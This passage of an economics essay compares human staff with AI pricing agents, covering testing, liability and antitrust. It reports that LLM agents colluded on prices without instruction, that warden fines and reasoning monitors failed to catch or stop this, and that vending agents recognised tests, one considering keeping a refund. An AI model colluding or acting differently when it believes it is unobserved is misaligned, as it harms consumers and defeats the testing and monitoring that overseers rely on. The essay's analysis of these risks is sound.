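| Supervision | Logs | The firm can record every price and the data behind it, but somebody has to review them |
| Trial period | Simulation | The firm can repeat a situation thousands of times, but the simulation may omit something important |
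| Dismissal | Replacement | The firm can switch programs overnight, but the threat of doing so usually has no effect |

A long-lived AI agent may have something like a career. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes contracts for personal agents that serve the same user for weeks, in which good work affects an agent's tenure, memory and reputation. In this model, the agent's patience depends on whether it will continue to exist as the same agent. The paper adds that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, and proposes measuring that response. This is sensible because Lu and colleagues found that an ordinary version of GPT-4o cooperated too much in economic games and responded only weakly to changes in the payoffs. A promised bonus might have little effect on such a model.

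Firms don't all have access to the same tools. Stocker and Lehr point out that closed commercial models usually restrict changes to their internal settings, so many users can do little more than write prompts. Firms that can fine-tune a model may also change behavior they didn't mean to change. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model to write insecure computer code, and the model also suggested that a user having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin.

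A salesperson who reaches a discount limit can ask a manager for an exception, which is useful when a good customer has an unusual order. To get the same flexibility with a hard price bound, the firm has to decide in advance when the program should pass a case to a person.

### Testing once, copying everywhere

An employer learns about a new salesperson slowly. Suppose one negotiation in 200 leads to a disastrous discount. If a new employee handles 100 negotiations during a trial period, the problem has only a 39% chance of showing up. If the firm runs an AI agent through 1,000 simulated negotiations, the chance is over 99%. The firm can then change the prompt and rerun exactly the same negotiations, whereas an employee repeating them would remember the first attempt.

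The test has to resemble the real job, and the agent has to behave the same way in both. Hadfield and Koh wrote in 2025 that AI agents would be unable to tell a laboratory from the real world for the foreseeable future. But by mid-2026 the vending agents described earlier had begun to tell the difference, and one considered keeping a customer's refund because the customer wasn't real. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave on the job for a recent language model than for a Q-learning program, which can't recognize a test.

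A mistake that testing doesn't catch will affect every product and shop the program sets prices for. Suppose a chain has 100 store managers who each misjudge the best price of a product by about $5, some too high and others too low. If their errors are independent, the chain's average price will typically be wrong by only about 50 cents. If one program sets the price in every shop and makes a $5 error, the average will be wrong by $5.

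An error copied to all 100 stores by one program needn't cost the chain more in an average year than separate errors by 100 managers, because each store's price is just as wrong. But the chain's losses will vary more, and competitors are more likely to notice. They might ignore low prices at a few stores, but a $5 cut at all 100 could start a price war. Hadfield and Koh warn that different firms may also use copies of the same agent, so that mistakes don't cancel out across the market. The chain can correct the program's mistake faster, though, since updating it takes an evening and retraining 100 managers could take months.

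### What the law can reach

An employee who is ordered to fix prices can refuse, resign or report the order. This matters a great deal to prosecutors because, as Leslie explains, price fixing leaves only similar prices as evidence, and these also occur under strong competition. Investigators often learn of the crime only when a participant confesses.

The lysine informer, Mark Whitacre, confessed almost by accident. He had invented a saboteur to extract money from his employer, ADM, and panicked when the FBI investigated. To distract the agents from his own fraud, he told them about the cartel, then wore a recording device to meetings. Leslie thinks the cartel might otherwise have lasted for years. American law also offers amnesty to the first firm that confesses, so every cartel member must worry about what the others' employees know.

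If software does the work of sales managers, fewer people may know enough to confess. The threat of prison does not deter software, and a fine on its owner will not change its prices unless somebody adds the fine to its objective or data. Even that may not be enough. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a copy of the pricing agents' language model acted as a warden and fined them, but the average price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64. Telling the agents that someone would monitor their behaviour and reasoning brought it down to $1.57, still well above the competitive price of $1.47. Garra's hidden penalty was more effective, so the design of the fine or the choice of model probably matters.

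Some AI agents refuse to fix prices, as GPT-5.5 did in Andon Labs' tests. But a firm that wanted a cartel could switch to a more compliant model, and the discarded model won't go to the authorities the way a dismissed employee might.

Software gives prosecutors one advantage because it leaves records. A boss can tell a salesperson over lunch to match a rival's price increases and leave no evidence, but an instruction to an algorithm has to exist as a prompt, a reward setting or a line of code. A prompt to punish any competitor that cuts its price may be good evidence of what the firm intended. The employees who wrote it can still go to prison or seek leniency.

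The harder case is a prompt that only asks for profit. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that language models could leave courts without the evidence they use to distinguish collusion from competition. Its agents reached high prices without any instruction to collude, so the prompt wasn't evidence against the firm. The steering experiment showed that the agents' written reasoning didn't reveal how collusive their behaviour was either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) also argues that monitoring such reasoning can't detect collusion.

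The certification paper therefore proposes that the law presume a firm using such an agent intends to collude, unless the firm can show that the agent behaves competitively. Agents would have to pass tests in realistic markets before setting real prices. Testers would keep the benchmarks private and replace them often, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them.

One objection is that courts tolerate tacit collusion by people, so the paper's proposal would hold machines to a stricter standard. The paper replies that the law tolerates it only because it is hard for people to sustain and hard for courts to prove, and that AI removes the first difficulty. Collusion is indeed hard to prove, but the case for presuming guilt is weaker, because most of the paper's experiments use one small model, and GPT-5.4 did compete when told to avoid collusion. Testing agents makes sense even without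 the presumption, since it would help honest firms learn how the agents they bought behave.

Hadfield and Koh discuss who should be liable when nobody intended the result. One option is to register every AI agent to a person or company that is liable for everything it does, but courts are usually reluctant to punish people for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent. Another option is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court could seize. That would compensate victims, but it would deter the agent only if its objective gave some weight to keeping those assets.

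### A retailer that wants loyal customers

Suppose a retailer sells coffee to customers who order once a month. At its usual price, it makes a margin of $10 per order, and 95% of customers order again the next month. At a higher price, it makes $12, and 93% order again. The table shows the total margin per customer, without discounting later months.

| Period counted | Usual price | Higher price |
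|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $28.53 | $33.54 |
| 1 year | $91.93 | $99.67 |
| 2 years | $141.60 | $141.39 |
| 3 years | $168.44 | $158.85 |
| No limit | $200.00 | $171.43 |

The owner prefers the usual price because they want loyal customers and long-run margin, but a pricing manager with an annual bonus would choose the higher price.

A better pay plan would give the manager a salary plus 1% of the margin from today's customers over the next three years, payable at the end. Holmström favours similarly long waits for executives' share-based pay. With 10,000 customers, the manager earns about $960 more by keeping the usual price. But a new competitor or a bad harvest could also change the three-year total. If such events give the bonus a standard deviation of $6,000, and the manager's risk aversion is 0.0001 per dollar, bearing the risk is as bad for the manager as losing $1,800. The retailer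 would have to add $1,800 to the salary to make up for this, far less than the $96,000 of margin at stake.

The three-year wait is likely to make the plan fail. A manager who expects to leave next year and forfeit the bonus has no financial reason to care about it. The retailer might then reward a quicker measure of loyalty, such as by paying $1 for every customer who orders in December. The manager could send $15 vouchers to people who had stopped buying, and each order that used one would lose the retailer $5 and earn the manager $1. Customer surveys aren't a reliable alternative because, as Holmström notes, people with bad experiences are more likely to respond, and some important customers don't have time to.

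Suppose the retailer instead tells an algorithm to maximise the margin from today's customers over the next 36 months, while never pricing below cost and staying within set limits. The algorithm has no plans to leave and no dislike of risk. If its estimates match the table, it will keep the usual price.

The algorithm is likely to fail by treating loyalty as a sign that customers will pay more. Suppose it can charge customers different prices. It finds that 97% of customers who have been with the retailer for five years order again at the usual price, and 96.8% at a higher one. It predicts that each will spend about $222 over 36 months at the usual price and $259 at the higher price, so it charges the most loyal customers more than newcomers.

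These estimates could be accurate as long as the loyal customers don't know what newcomers pay. The data contain no example of what happens when they find out. If they discovered the difference after a year and all left, the retailer would have earned only about $121 from each. A human manager might have foreseen their anger, although the Wells Fargo managers' experience suggests that pressure to meet a target can override such judgement.

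The retailer can prevent this failure by requiring the same price for old and new customers, but only if it thinks of the rule beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving AI systems information about an organisation's wider success as well as their immediate task. Here the objective could include complaints, recommendations to friends and bad publicity. These signals often arrive late and reflect many decisions, so the algorithm would have difficulty learning which price had caused them.

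A manager could look for such gaps by reading complaints and checking which customers pay the most. That work is hard to measure, so the retailer should probably pay the manager a fixed salary. A bonus based on the algorithm's margin would give the manager a reason not to correct the higher price for loyal customers.
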